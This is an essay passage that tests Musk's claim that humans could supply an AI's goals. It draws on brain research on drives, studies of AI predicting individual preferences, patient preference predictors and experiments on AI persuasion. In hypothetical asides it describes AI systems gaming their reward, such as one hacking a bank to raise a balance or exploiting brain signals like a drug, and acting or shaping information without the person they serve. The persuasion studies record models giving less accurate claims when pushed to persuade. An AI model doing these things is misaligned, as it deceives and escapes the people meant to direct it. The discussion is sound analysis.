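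Signals also travel in both directions between the supposed layers. In *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain*, Pessoa (2017) describes loops in which almost the whole cortex sends signals to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, and receives signals back through the thalamus. The amygdala is widely connected too, and when researchers chemically inactivated it in macaques, activity in several areas of the cortex became less coordinated. Pessoa argues that large networks together produce emotion, and that the same region can belong to several networks and change its role from one moment to the next. On this view, it doesn't make much sense to ask whether the cortex serves the limbic system, because neither is a unit that could serve or command the other.

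Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, think that the limbic system and the neocortex really are different, though they call the lizard-brain story "utterly false". Using measurements from 182 mammal species, they predicted the size of several brain parts from the size of a central core, then compared the predictions with the actual sizes. Species whose olfactory system (here including the amygdala) was larger than predicted tended to have a smaller neocortex than predicted (a correlation of −0.63) and a larger hippocampus (0.46). In the nine-banded armadillo, which finds its food largely by smell, the hippocampus is twice the predicted size and the neocortex is smaller than predicted by a factor of 2.8.

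Their explanation, however, divides the brain by how it stores information and has nothing to do with wants. They trained artificial neural networks on different kinds of information and arranged what the networks had learned on flat sheets, like a cortex. Vision, touch and hearing produced orderly maps, in which neighbouring points on the sheet responded to neighbouring parts of the input. Smell and a kind of memory for relationships produced scattered maps. On this account, an armadillo's large hippocampus isn't a sign that armadillos want more than monkeys do. Imam and colleagues also leave the hypothalamus, which does much of the work of controlling hunger, off their list of the limbic system's main parts.

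LeDoux himself wanted to keep MacLean's ideas that emotions involve relatively primitive circuits conserved across mammals, and that thinking may involve different circuits that can work somewhat independently of them. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (LeDoux, 2012), he calls the conserved ones survival circuits. They deal with defence, food and energy, fluids, body temperature and reproduction. He distinguishes them from feelings such as fear or joy, which they influence only indirectly. A defender of Musk could give up the idea of a limbic system and still argue that circuits like these supply the wants.

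### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed this idea furthest. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 3. Two subsystems*, part of an online series he revised in January 2026, he calls the triune brain "rubbish" but admits that his own picture resembles it. He lists Musk among the people who give a similar account, and complains that they keep the old assumptions about an old brain and a new brain.

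Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at the start of life and become useful through experience. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume does. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. The rest is the steering subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly specified by genes. This division puts the hippocampus and amygdala, two of the most famous limbic structures, in the same subsystem as the cortex. If anything in the brain has the role that Musk gives to the limbic system, it is the steering subsystem, a much smaller and less famous part.

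The steering subsystem can produce some behaviour alone. For example, mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. But the steering subsystem's most important job, in Byrnes's account, is to train the rest of the brain. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may use roughly similar learning methods, but they learn different things partly because the squirrel's brainstem sends a reward signal for burying nuts and the human's sends one for, say, gaining social status. Similarly, one learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

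When a child lacks energy, circuits in her hypothalamus make her feel hungry and make food more rewarding. If she then bites into cake for the first time, her brainstem receives taste signals through its own pathway, separate from the one that leads to the cortex. Its inborn wiring responds to sweet, energy-rich food with a reward. That reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before it, such as reaching for the brown thing on the plate.

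Byrnes thinks her learning subsystem contains hundreds or even thousands of small predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste. The next time she thinks about cake, the predictors forecast sweetness before she has moved. Byrnes calls their combined forecasts a scorecard. Circuits in the steering subsystem use the scorecard and information about the state of her body to rate the thought as good or bad. If the rating is good, the thought lasts long enough to turn into a plan, perhaps to ask her grandmother for another slice. Otherwise it fades and a different thought replaces it.

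The steering subsystem doesn't need to contain the idea of cake, and Byrnes argues that it couldn't read such an idea directly from the cortex. Because the cortex learns from scratch, different neurons come to represent cake in different children, so genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to a reward circuit. Forecasts avoid this problem because a forecast of sweetness arrives at the same inborn circuit whether the child was thinking of cake, mangoes or a birthday party.

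This is a good replacement for Musk's second premise, that a less intelligent part of a mind can set the goals of a more intelligent part without understanding it. It explains how the less intelligent part does this, but also shows that "setting the goals" overstates what that part does.

Byrnes separates innate drives from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt. A drive is inborn circuitry that makes some things rewarding and others unpleasant. Nothing in the brainstem detects debt, so a person has to learn what debt is and come to link the idea with forecasts of things that the steering subsystem does respond to, perhaps shame or other people's anger. The goal therefore depends on both learning and innate drives. Byrnes also doesn't expect drives to match the words people use for motives. When he writes about drives related to altruism, he means that some circuit in the brainstem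 helps to explain why people sometimes find it rewarding to be kind, not that the brainstem contains the dictionary's concept of altruism.

What a merger would preserve of the novelist in the earlier examples depends on this distinction. Her drives might include a liking for praise, curiosity, and discomfort when she is alone for too long, but none of these is a drive to write her novel. The novel depends on what she has read, her quarrels with her sister, and six years of work recorded only in her learning subsystem. An AI that served her whole brain, as in Musk's 2017 version, could in principle help her finish it. In the 2024 version, where the will comes from the limbic system alone, the novel would be only one of many ways to satisfy her drives, and an AI could satisfy them all in other ways.

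Byrnes presents this account as his own belief and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a remarkable synthesis, but its author was already inclined to agree, having argued since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. Pessoa's evidence of dense two-way connections counts against any picture of two separate agents, but Byrnes also rejects that picture and prefers to think of two gears in one machine.

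### Drives that change the plan

The best evidence for steering comes from cases where the body's needs change what an animal wants before it has had a chance to learn. In an experiment that Byrnes discusses, rats learned that a cue came before an intensely salty taste, and they avoided the cue. When the rats later became short of salt, they sought out the cue at once, although everything they had learned about it was bad. In Byrnes's interpretation, the rats' general estimate of the cue's value was still negative, but a separate predictor forecast the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem overrode the estimate because the rats lacked salt.

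The experiment supports Musk's premise better than an ordinary example of hunger would. A hungry person who goes to a supermarket may just be repeating what worked before. The rats had never benefited from approaching the cue, so the new want can't have been a habit. But their need for salt led them to the cue only because they had learned what it predicted.

LeDoux's work on fear describes the same combination of inborn response and learned trigger. A rat hears a tone and then gets an electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings, often after only one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate, blood pressure and hormones. The rat doesn't have to learn how to freeze. Experience only determines what triggers the response, which can be a sound that no wild rat has ever had reason to fear.

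*The Neuropsychology of Emotion and Emotion Regulation* reports that damage to the cortex in people can distort their emotional lives in many ways without removing their ability to have emotions, and that several lines of evidence place the basis of core emotional experience below the cortex. This fits both Musk's and Byrnes's views. But a patient can have emotions without being able to form or pursue a sensible goal, so the evidence supports only the part of the process below the cortex.

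The usual evidence for the link between the cortex and the limbic system comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with frontal lobe damage. The man Sutskever described, who could solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks, had much the same difficulty. *Doubled-Edged Swords in the Biology of Conflict* cites Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* as the clearest case against treating thought and emotion as separate domains of the brain, and *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* cites his work among the evidence that emotion contributes to social decisions. People making arguments like Musk's often use such patients to show that intelligence is idle without feeling, and the patients do suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough for a good decision. But the frontal lobes are part of the cortex. If damage there leaves people unable to use their emotions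 in making choices, then the cortex helps turn wants into something a person can act on, rather than simply carrying them out.

Byrnes gives a less clinical example from high-functioning sociopaths he has known. He says they could understand honour and justice well enough to answer questions about them, but weren't motivated by either. He infers that ordinary moral motivation depends on inborn social drives, which are much weaker in some people. This is close to Hume's view of reason and the passions, but Byrnes's evidence here is a handful of acquaintances.

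### Control from above

People also overrule their drives, sometimes for years. *Doubled-Edged Swords in the Biology of Conflict* gives the frontal cortex a large role in delaying rewards, planning far ahead, regulating emotions and controlling impulses, which it sums up as doing the right thing when that is harder. If the cortex only served the limbic system, it would be strange for so much of its most developed region to be occupied with overriding limbic drives.

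For example, two people may be equally hungry at noon, but one eats lunch while the other, who is fasting for Ramadan, waits until sunset. They act differently because of what they have learned and what they believe. Byrnes would reply that the desire to fast also comes from the steering subsystem. In his view, all motivation ultimately does, and people are wrong to attribute their noble aims to the cortex and their embarrassing ones to the brainstem. If he is right, a hunger striker's wish for freedom originates in the steering subsystem, as the wish to eat does.

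That reply resembles Musk's habit of calling every motive limbic, and it risks being just as empty. Byrnes's version is better because it could turn out to be false. He specifies which structures generate the signals, and his account implies that someone who lacked a certain drive could understand the corresponding values perfectly without caring about them. But even if he is right about fasting, the steering subsystem contains nothing about Ramadan. It supplies both hunger and whatever drives make devotion rewarding, and what the person has learned determines which of them prevails on a given day. This gives the cortex substantial control, even if it can't create a motive from nothing.

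The scorecard suggests how such control could work. Someone frightened by turbulence often feels calmer after reminding herself that it is like driving on a bumpy road. Psychologists call this cognitive reappraisal. In Byrnes's model, the cortex's new thought would change the forecasts that the steering subsystem receives, and the inborn circuits there would respond to the new forecasts. Some people can cry on purpose in the same way, by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. LeDoux similarly says that learning can attach inborn responses to new triggers, and that people can regulate how strong the responses are and how long they last.

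People who use contraception still satisfy their drive for sex, but avoid the result that made the drive useful to their ancestors. Musk can therefore count contraception as an example of the cortex serving the limbic system, although it may seem to show intelligence defeating a basic drive. The precedent is less reassuring for people who expect to act as the limbic system for a more intelligent AI. The AI could give them every satisfaction they signal for while preventing the things that used to accompany those satisfactions.

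Drugs go further, because they act on the signals themselves. Heroin gives a powerful reward to someone who has done nothing that would normally earn one. Buying it takes planning, so the cortex helps to bypass the usual ways of earning reward. But in an addicted person the drug reshapes what the cortex plans for, and neither part is meaningfully in control. Appetite suppressants are a more encouraging example. People take them because they would like to be less hungry, and the drugs reduce the hunger instead of satisfying it. For most of history, people had few ways to reduce hunger other than eating. Many now use these drugs, which suggests that the cortex served hunger for so long partly because it had few alternatives.

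### An intelligence with no drives

Musk's argument also works only if the AI has no competing wants of its own. Jeff Hawkins, a technologist turned brain researcher whose writings helped lead Byrnes to his own two-part picture, offers some support for this from brain research. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns a model of the world, the neocortex, and an older part with drives. He argues that the model has no more goals or values of its own than a map does, and that greed and the urge to survive come from the older part. Since he wants to build only the equivalent of the neocortex, he doesn't expect the AI to turn against anyone.

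Byrnes accepts nearly all of this but rejects the conclusion. A map doesn't do anything, so nobody will be content with one. To get a machine that acts, developers will have to add something that works as a steering subsystem, and whether the machine is safe will depend on what they add. Byrnes thinks the easiest choices are bad. A programmer who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance, and this would work until the AI became capable enough to hack into the bank.

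He also finds a contradiction in how Hawkins describes people. Hawkins writes that "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, are trapped in a body largely under the control of "an ignorant brute, the old brain", which could ruin our hopes for a better future. But if the neocortex has no goals, it has no hopes to ruin, and the wish for a better future must depend on the old brain as much as greed does.

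Hawkins's view is closer to what Musk needs, but Byrnes has the better argument. A pure cortex would be an ideal partner for a human limbic system because it would have no reason to do anything until someone connected it to one. But it would be hard to sell, and the training that makes an AI useful would already have given it some of the goals Musk wants humans to supply. Byrnes does list one drive that would suit Musk perfectly, a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but adds that nobody knows how to build it. His series now gives high priority to research on designing reward signals, according to a summary posted with *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

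### What holds the two parts together

In Byrnes's account, the cortex serves the steering subsystem mainly because it is trained to. The cortex starts with nothing useful in it, and from the first days of life the steering subsystem's signals, its only source of reward, shape what it learns to pursue. An AI would already be trained when it started serving a person, so it would be more like an adult employee than a child.

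Engineers could try to continue the AI's training after the merger, using signals from the person's brain as its reward. This would reproduce the brain's arrangement more closely than anything Musk has described. But an AI trained to produce a certain pattern of brain activity would learn to use whatever produced it most reliably, which might be something like heroin. The cortex has the same incentive, but it has mostly been limited to drugs like opium and alcohol, and it can't redesign the hypothalamus.

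The steering subsystem also has its own sources of information, which may matter as much as the training. Byrnes points out that sight, taste and smell each reach it by pathways that don't depend on the cortex's interpretation, and that it also receives signals about pain and hunger. He says he would put two sensory systems into an AI as well, and disagrees with people who consider the duplication a sign of clumsy evolution. Without their own sensory input, the inborn circuits would have only the learned forecasts and couldn't correct a wrong one. For example, a person who is entirely convinced that she has eaten enough will still get hungry if she hasn't.

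Someone merged with an AI might not have that protection. If the AI chose what she read, summarised her messages and predicted how each plan would turn out, her feelings about the plans would be responses to its forecasts. She could have real feelings about events that weren't going to happen. To keep the limbic system's position, she would need to know something of the results without relying on the AI. Designers could meet at least part of this requirement, for instance by leaving her with friends, newspapers and doctors that the AI didn't influence.

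The cortex and the steering subsystem also share a body, and Pessoa describes how each has connections to and from it. The hypothalamus helps to control hormones and automatic functions such as heart rate, but so do parts of the cingulate cortex, and another area of cortex, the insula, receives information about the state of the whole body. Sensors could give an AI some of this. It would be harder to make the AI and the person act together, as two parts of one body must. A person torn between the gym and the café has to reach some settlement before she leaves the house, because she has only one pair of legs. An AI with its own robots and bank accounts could act without waiting for her to agree. That is a problem even if the AI would never abandon her and can't survive her death, because it could still act without her in everyday matters.

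Evolution then had a very long time to fit the parts together. Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple learning system steered by signals from a simple brainstem and hypothalamus, and he suspects that insects have a related arrangement. Animals whose drives and learning worked badly together probably left fewer descendants. The sizes of the parts still follow each other closely. In the measurements by Imam and colleagues, the volumes of the neocortex and the brain's core have a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale across the 182 species.

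An AI has no such history with human drives. It may have learned a lot about them from human writing, but it could understand them without having them, like the sociopaths Byrnes describes. Sarma and Hay propose an AI that would start with the values mammals share. It would have more in common with the person it serves than a pure cortex would, but it would also have attachments and a temper of its own, and Musk's argument depends on the AI having neither.

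## Whether AI can know what people want without asking

Musk's argument requires the AI to keep needing living people, and it would have little need of them if it could reliably predict their choices. In studies up to November 2026, models often match a group's overall answers but are poor at predicting which members will differ, and their lead over simpler methods shrinks when the questions are unfamiliar. Even with better predictions, people's actions wouldn't always show what they are trying to achieve, and a correct guess about someone's decision might not be able to replace it.

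### A thousand interviewed people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

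*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the original result as a relative accuracy of 85 per cent, meaning that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the raw scores.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
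|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model told the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model given both, and trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

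By the relative measure, 72.8 per cent becomes 92 per cent, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent. It is fairer to say that the interview and survey together took the model about two thirds of the way from the most common answer to people's own consistency.

That is still a lot to learn from two hours of talk, and accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each transcript.

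The interviews didn't help predict behaviour that involved real money. Participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played a second time. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how their values translate into choices when something is at stake. An AI that relied on what the novelist said about herself could have the same problem.

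### Getting the group right and the person wrong

Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 prefer tea to coffee. A model that assigns "tea" to 70 of the 100 at random, and "coffee" to the rest, matches the group's overall split without identifying who prefers which. On average, it will be right about 58 people, compared with 70 if it assigned "tea" to everyone.

Something like this happens with digital twins, which are language models given one person's data so that they answer as that person would. Peng and colleagues used twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions, including ones about their personality, abilities and finances. In earlier tests on questions held back from the same surveys, such twins had reached a relative accuracy of 88 per cent. The researchers invited the original people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms,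 and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

The researchers scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would get 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Models told only the person's demographics got 0.746, models told nothing got 0.734, and random answers got 0.629. The twins did better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between their answers and the real ones was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for models given only demographics.

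Park and colleagues later ran a similar check on their own simulations, with a more encouraging result. The simulations based on demographics agreed more often with a generic simulation given no information about the person (75 per cent) than with the person (61 per cent). When the interview and survey answers were used, agreement with the person rose to 73 per cent and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 per cent. It is hard to tell whether the result was better because their model was newer than the one used for the twins or because their questions were closer to what the interviews had covered.

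Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that digital twins can show roughly the same effect as a group of people while barely predicting how individuals differ. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice affects what people choose, the wording had a standardised effect of 0.76 on people and 0.94 on their twins. But once the effect of the wording was removed, the correlation between individuals and their twins was 0.003. Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The researchers then tried newer models on a question about political parties, where knowing someone's party should help a great deal, and the best average correlation was 0.22.

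Describing a person to a model can even make it treat them more like a stereotype. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to group averages, but did so by pushing everyone towards the typical member of their group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a simple predictor that used only people's demographics. None beat it at predicting individual answers to the General Social Survey, and on the World Values Survey they were 14 to 22 percentage points worse.

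In the collective version of Musk's argument, an AI would serve the sum of what billions of people want. It could in principle work from the totals, without knowing what each person wants. If models can reliably predict what groups want before they can do so for individuals, humanity as a whole could lose its continuing role in supplying goals before any particular person did.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

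A model's predictions of what someone will do next can look better than they are when its input includes something similar she has just done. Much of the dispute over Centaur, the best-known model of human choices, is about this problem. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by training Meta's Llama model on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur takes the instructions and a record of what a participant has done so far, and predicts the next choice.

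The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent to the choices these people made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models psychologists built for particular experiments. It also predicted people's choices better than a specialised model when a story about magic carpets replaced the spaceships in Centaur's training data, and better than ordinary Llama on logical reasoning, which Centaur's training had left out.

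Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why such scores can mislead. In one game, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A rule that the player will repeat her last choice predicts most rounds correctly and fails when she switches, but if the rule were used to play the game, it would never switch. When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had found humanlike behaviour when they let Centaur play three other games on its own, but Namazova and colleagues tested one of those three and found that Centaur's behaviour differed substantially from people's.

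Another test, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. A model that understood the order would have predicted J, but Centaur still predicted the real choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks tested. It had apparently picked up patterns in the sequences of answers, though it did better with the proper instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition.

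That criticism matters a good deal to psychologists but perhaps less to the novelist, because an AI that anticipated her without understanding her could still be useful on most days. The repetition rule is more worrying, since it fails when the player changes course. If the novelist decided to give up the book, an AI that had learned mainly from her habits would be least reliable when her part in setting the goal mattered most.

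*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best broad result of 2026. Its model, Chiron, was trained on about a million decisions, mostly questionnaire answers. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron tries to pick the answers that person gave to other questions. It was right 50.4 per cent of the time across 29 domains, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 39 and 42 per cent.

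Chiron scored 52.2 per cent on new people in the 25 domains it had trained on, almost 10 points more than the next best model. In four domains left out of its prediction training, it scored 39.1 per cent and led by only 2 points. Those questions were probably harder, since the other models also did worse on them, but that doesn't explain why Chiron lost most of its lead. The new domains were still questionnaires, mainly about personality and interests, and a superintelligence would presumably give people stranger things to decide.

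*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) had more success with new situations. It described each player of an economic game by a few traits, such as trust and aversion to risk, and adjusted the strength of each trait until a language model with that profile chose as the player had. The profiles could then predict the same people's behaviour in games with different rules. Past choices may predict future choices better than interviews do, at least when the new game resembles the old ones.

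Ordinary AI assistants may be a poor starting point for predicting what people want. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on experiments with 208,021 participants. The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting what people did, and the decline was larger in newer models. Adding a participant's age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire results made almost no difference. But Centaur, which had extra training on human choices, did better than its starting model on tasks outside its training data, so assistants aren't bound to predict people badly. An AI connected to someone's brain for years would also have far more to learn from than any of these models had.

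### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Suppose an AI learned to predict everything the novelist would do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the AI still couldn't deduce what she wanted. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes her skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If π is her behaviour, then p(R) = π.

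The AI can observe π but not p or R, and it can make any R fit by choosing a suitable p. Here are two accounts of the novelist:

- She wants to finish her novel and always does what serves her wants best, so she writes.
- She wants never to finish it and always does what serves her wants worst, so she writes.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. In general, suppose a planner p with values R produces behaviour π, and let −p be the planner that acts on any set of values as p would act on the opposite set. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

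Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the AI can't rule out the second account by preferring simpler ones. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, reversing both signs adds very little. Some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one. One is that she has no preferences and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, including making each spelling mistake. The sensible account is longer because it has to list her actual biases and weaknesses.

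People understand each other because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that an AI would need some too, since it couldn't get them from observation alone. Simple assumptions would be enough to rule out the idea that a novelist is sabotaging herself in everything she does, but ordinary cases are harder. If she watches videos every evening instead of writing, she may prefer the videos, or she may want to write and lack the willpower. An AI that accepted the first explanation would find her better videos, while one that accepted the second might block them.

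The AI could ask her, but her answer would also be behaviour it has to interpret. It would have to assume that what she says about the videos is a better guide to what she wants than her watching them, which isn't always true.

A brain interface might help, because the proof covers only behaviour and an implant could also show some of what produces it. If the AI could see that she felt no pleasure from the videos, the second explanation would look more likely. But someone who is fasting has both a hunger signal and a plan to ignore it, and even a complete recording of both wouldn't show which one the AI should serve.

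### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors already have to decide for people they can't consult. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops, depriving her brain of oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want to be kept alive.

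When a patient cannot decide, the usual standard, substituted judgment, tells relatives to choose what the patient would have chosen. Their accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help them. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would probably want.

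Critics objected that this was the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most young women like S would refuse the tube, that isn't a reason S herself had. The strong version of this objection is that people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons and values she would have used. People using this evidence could also mistake a group's circumstances for its wishes. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to historical mistrust.

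Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised predictor. They would train a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions to make a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could consult. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want to keep the tube. The philosopher Mainz had pointed out that patients may also care how others reach the decision, so the predictor would also estimate how S would want it made, including how much say she would want her family to have.

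The proposal drew more than a dozen published replies. Two critics, Starke and Jox, doubted that a language model could grasp the personal reasoning behind someone's preferences, which they thought required knowing the person and her story. They then helped build a prototype, using somewhat different methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which is about as good as relatives or slightly better.

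Nobody can fully check such a predictor on the patients who need it. If S dies, she can't say whether the decision was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues recommend testing it on healthy people with imaginary cases, but accept that this doesn't remove the difficulty.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two questions in substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral question of whether others should therefore do it. Even a perfect predictor would answer only the factual question.

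### When the person can still decide

One view is that a correct prediction respects the patient because she gets the treatment she would have chosen. If S would have kept the tube, keeping it honours her wishes, whether the information came from her husband or a computer. On the other view, a choice has authority only because the person makes it. An accurate opinion poll doesn't elect anyone, and a man isn't engaged just because he is certain his girlfriend would accept. Korsgaard's account of reflection also favours this second view.

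The second view doesn't rule out a predictor for S. She can't choose, so someone else has to, and a good prediction may be the best evidence available. But the novelist is awake and can answer, so the medical case for relying on a prediction doesn't apply to her, however accurate the prediction is.

If correctly predicting what a person wants is enough, she still sets the goals even if the AI never asks her anything. But if the AI could also predict how her wants would change over the years, it could continue without her, and Musk's fifth premise would be false.

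Mainz's point gives her some protection. If she wants to be asked, a complete prediction of her preferences would include that, and the AI should ask her even when it knows the answer. But whether it asked would depend on how strong it judged this preference to be, and it might conclude that she didn't want to be bothered about most things.

If something becomes a person's goal only when she chooses it, the AI would always have a reason to ask her, because her answer would set the goal instead of just reporting it. This would give people the continuing role Musk describes, but for a moral rather than a practical reason. To make an AI keep asking even when it is confident of her answer, designers would have to make it value her decisions for their own sake.

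There is also a practical reason to ask. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues changed their answers to about one question in five within two weeks. Some of this was probably carelessness, but on some questions they may have had no settled opinion for a model to predict. The novelist might not know whether she wants to finish the book until someone asks and she has to think about it.

Two of the commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest combining prediction with choice. The predictor would fill in a patient's instructions while she was still well, and she could correct them before approving them. An AI could draft the novelist's goals in the same way and wait for her to agree. The decision would then be hers, unless reading the draft had changed what she wanted.

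## Whether AI changes what people want through conversation

If the AI's draft changed the novelist's mind, how much that mattered for the goal-setting role would depend on what changed. She might come to believe that most first novels sell badly, take a less favourable attitude to publishers, or choose to leave the manuscript shut for the evening. If she stopped wanting to be a novelist, a lasting goal would have changed. Musk's sixth premise, that people's wants would remain their own, is mainly about lasting goals, but the best-known experiments measured attitudes, usually within minutes of a conversation.

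### Persuasion in ten minutes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points towards the model's side, relative to a control group. A 200-word message from the same model moved them about 7 points.

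The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

False claims can change wants too, since the person in Hume's example would stop longing for the fruit even if the report that it tastes bad were false. But these experiments measured only attitudes toward policies. Someone whose attitude toward a tax policy moves from 40 to 50 may want the same things from a government as before but have a new opinion about how to get them.

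There is little sign so far that an AI that knew the novelist intimately would persuade her far more easily than a stranger could. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model personal information added only 0.4 points, while a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added 1.6. With open-weight models, they gained 2.3 points by having a second model predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which is harder to reconcile with the GPT-4.5 result. But the models in the UK experiments had at most a person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and party, which is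 far less than an implant might supply.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied attitudes to candidates and voting intentions. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. They estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one point. David Rand, who worked on the experiment, told Scientific American that the AI's effect was "not a huge effect". The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they had some reason to be on their guard.

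People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Similar comparisons in Canada and Poland gave differences of 6 to 10 points. A stated voting intention is closer than an attitude to an actual choice, but it is still a survey answer.

The strongest evidence on real choices comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments included nearly 19,000 conversations. AI shifted political attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a later experiment, participants received a £1 bonus, and either an AI or a canvasser asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the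 AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

The AI persuaded the donors to give up real money, but it may not have changed what they cared about. Its instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves, and someone who already wanted to help children might only have learned that donating was a good way to do it.

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from how much it could write. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The faster connection that Musk wants might therefore make the AI more persuasive, at least until it sends information faster than people can take it in.

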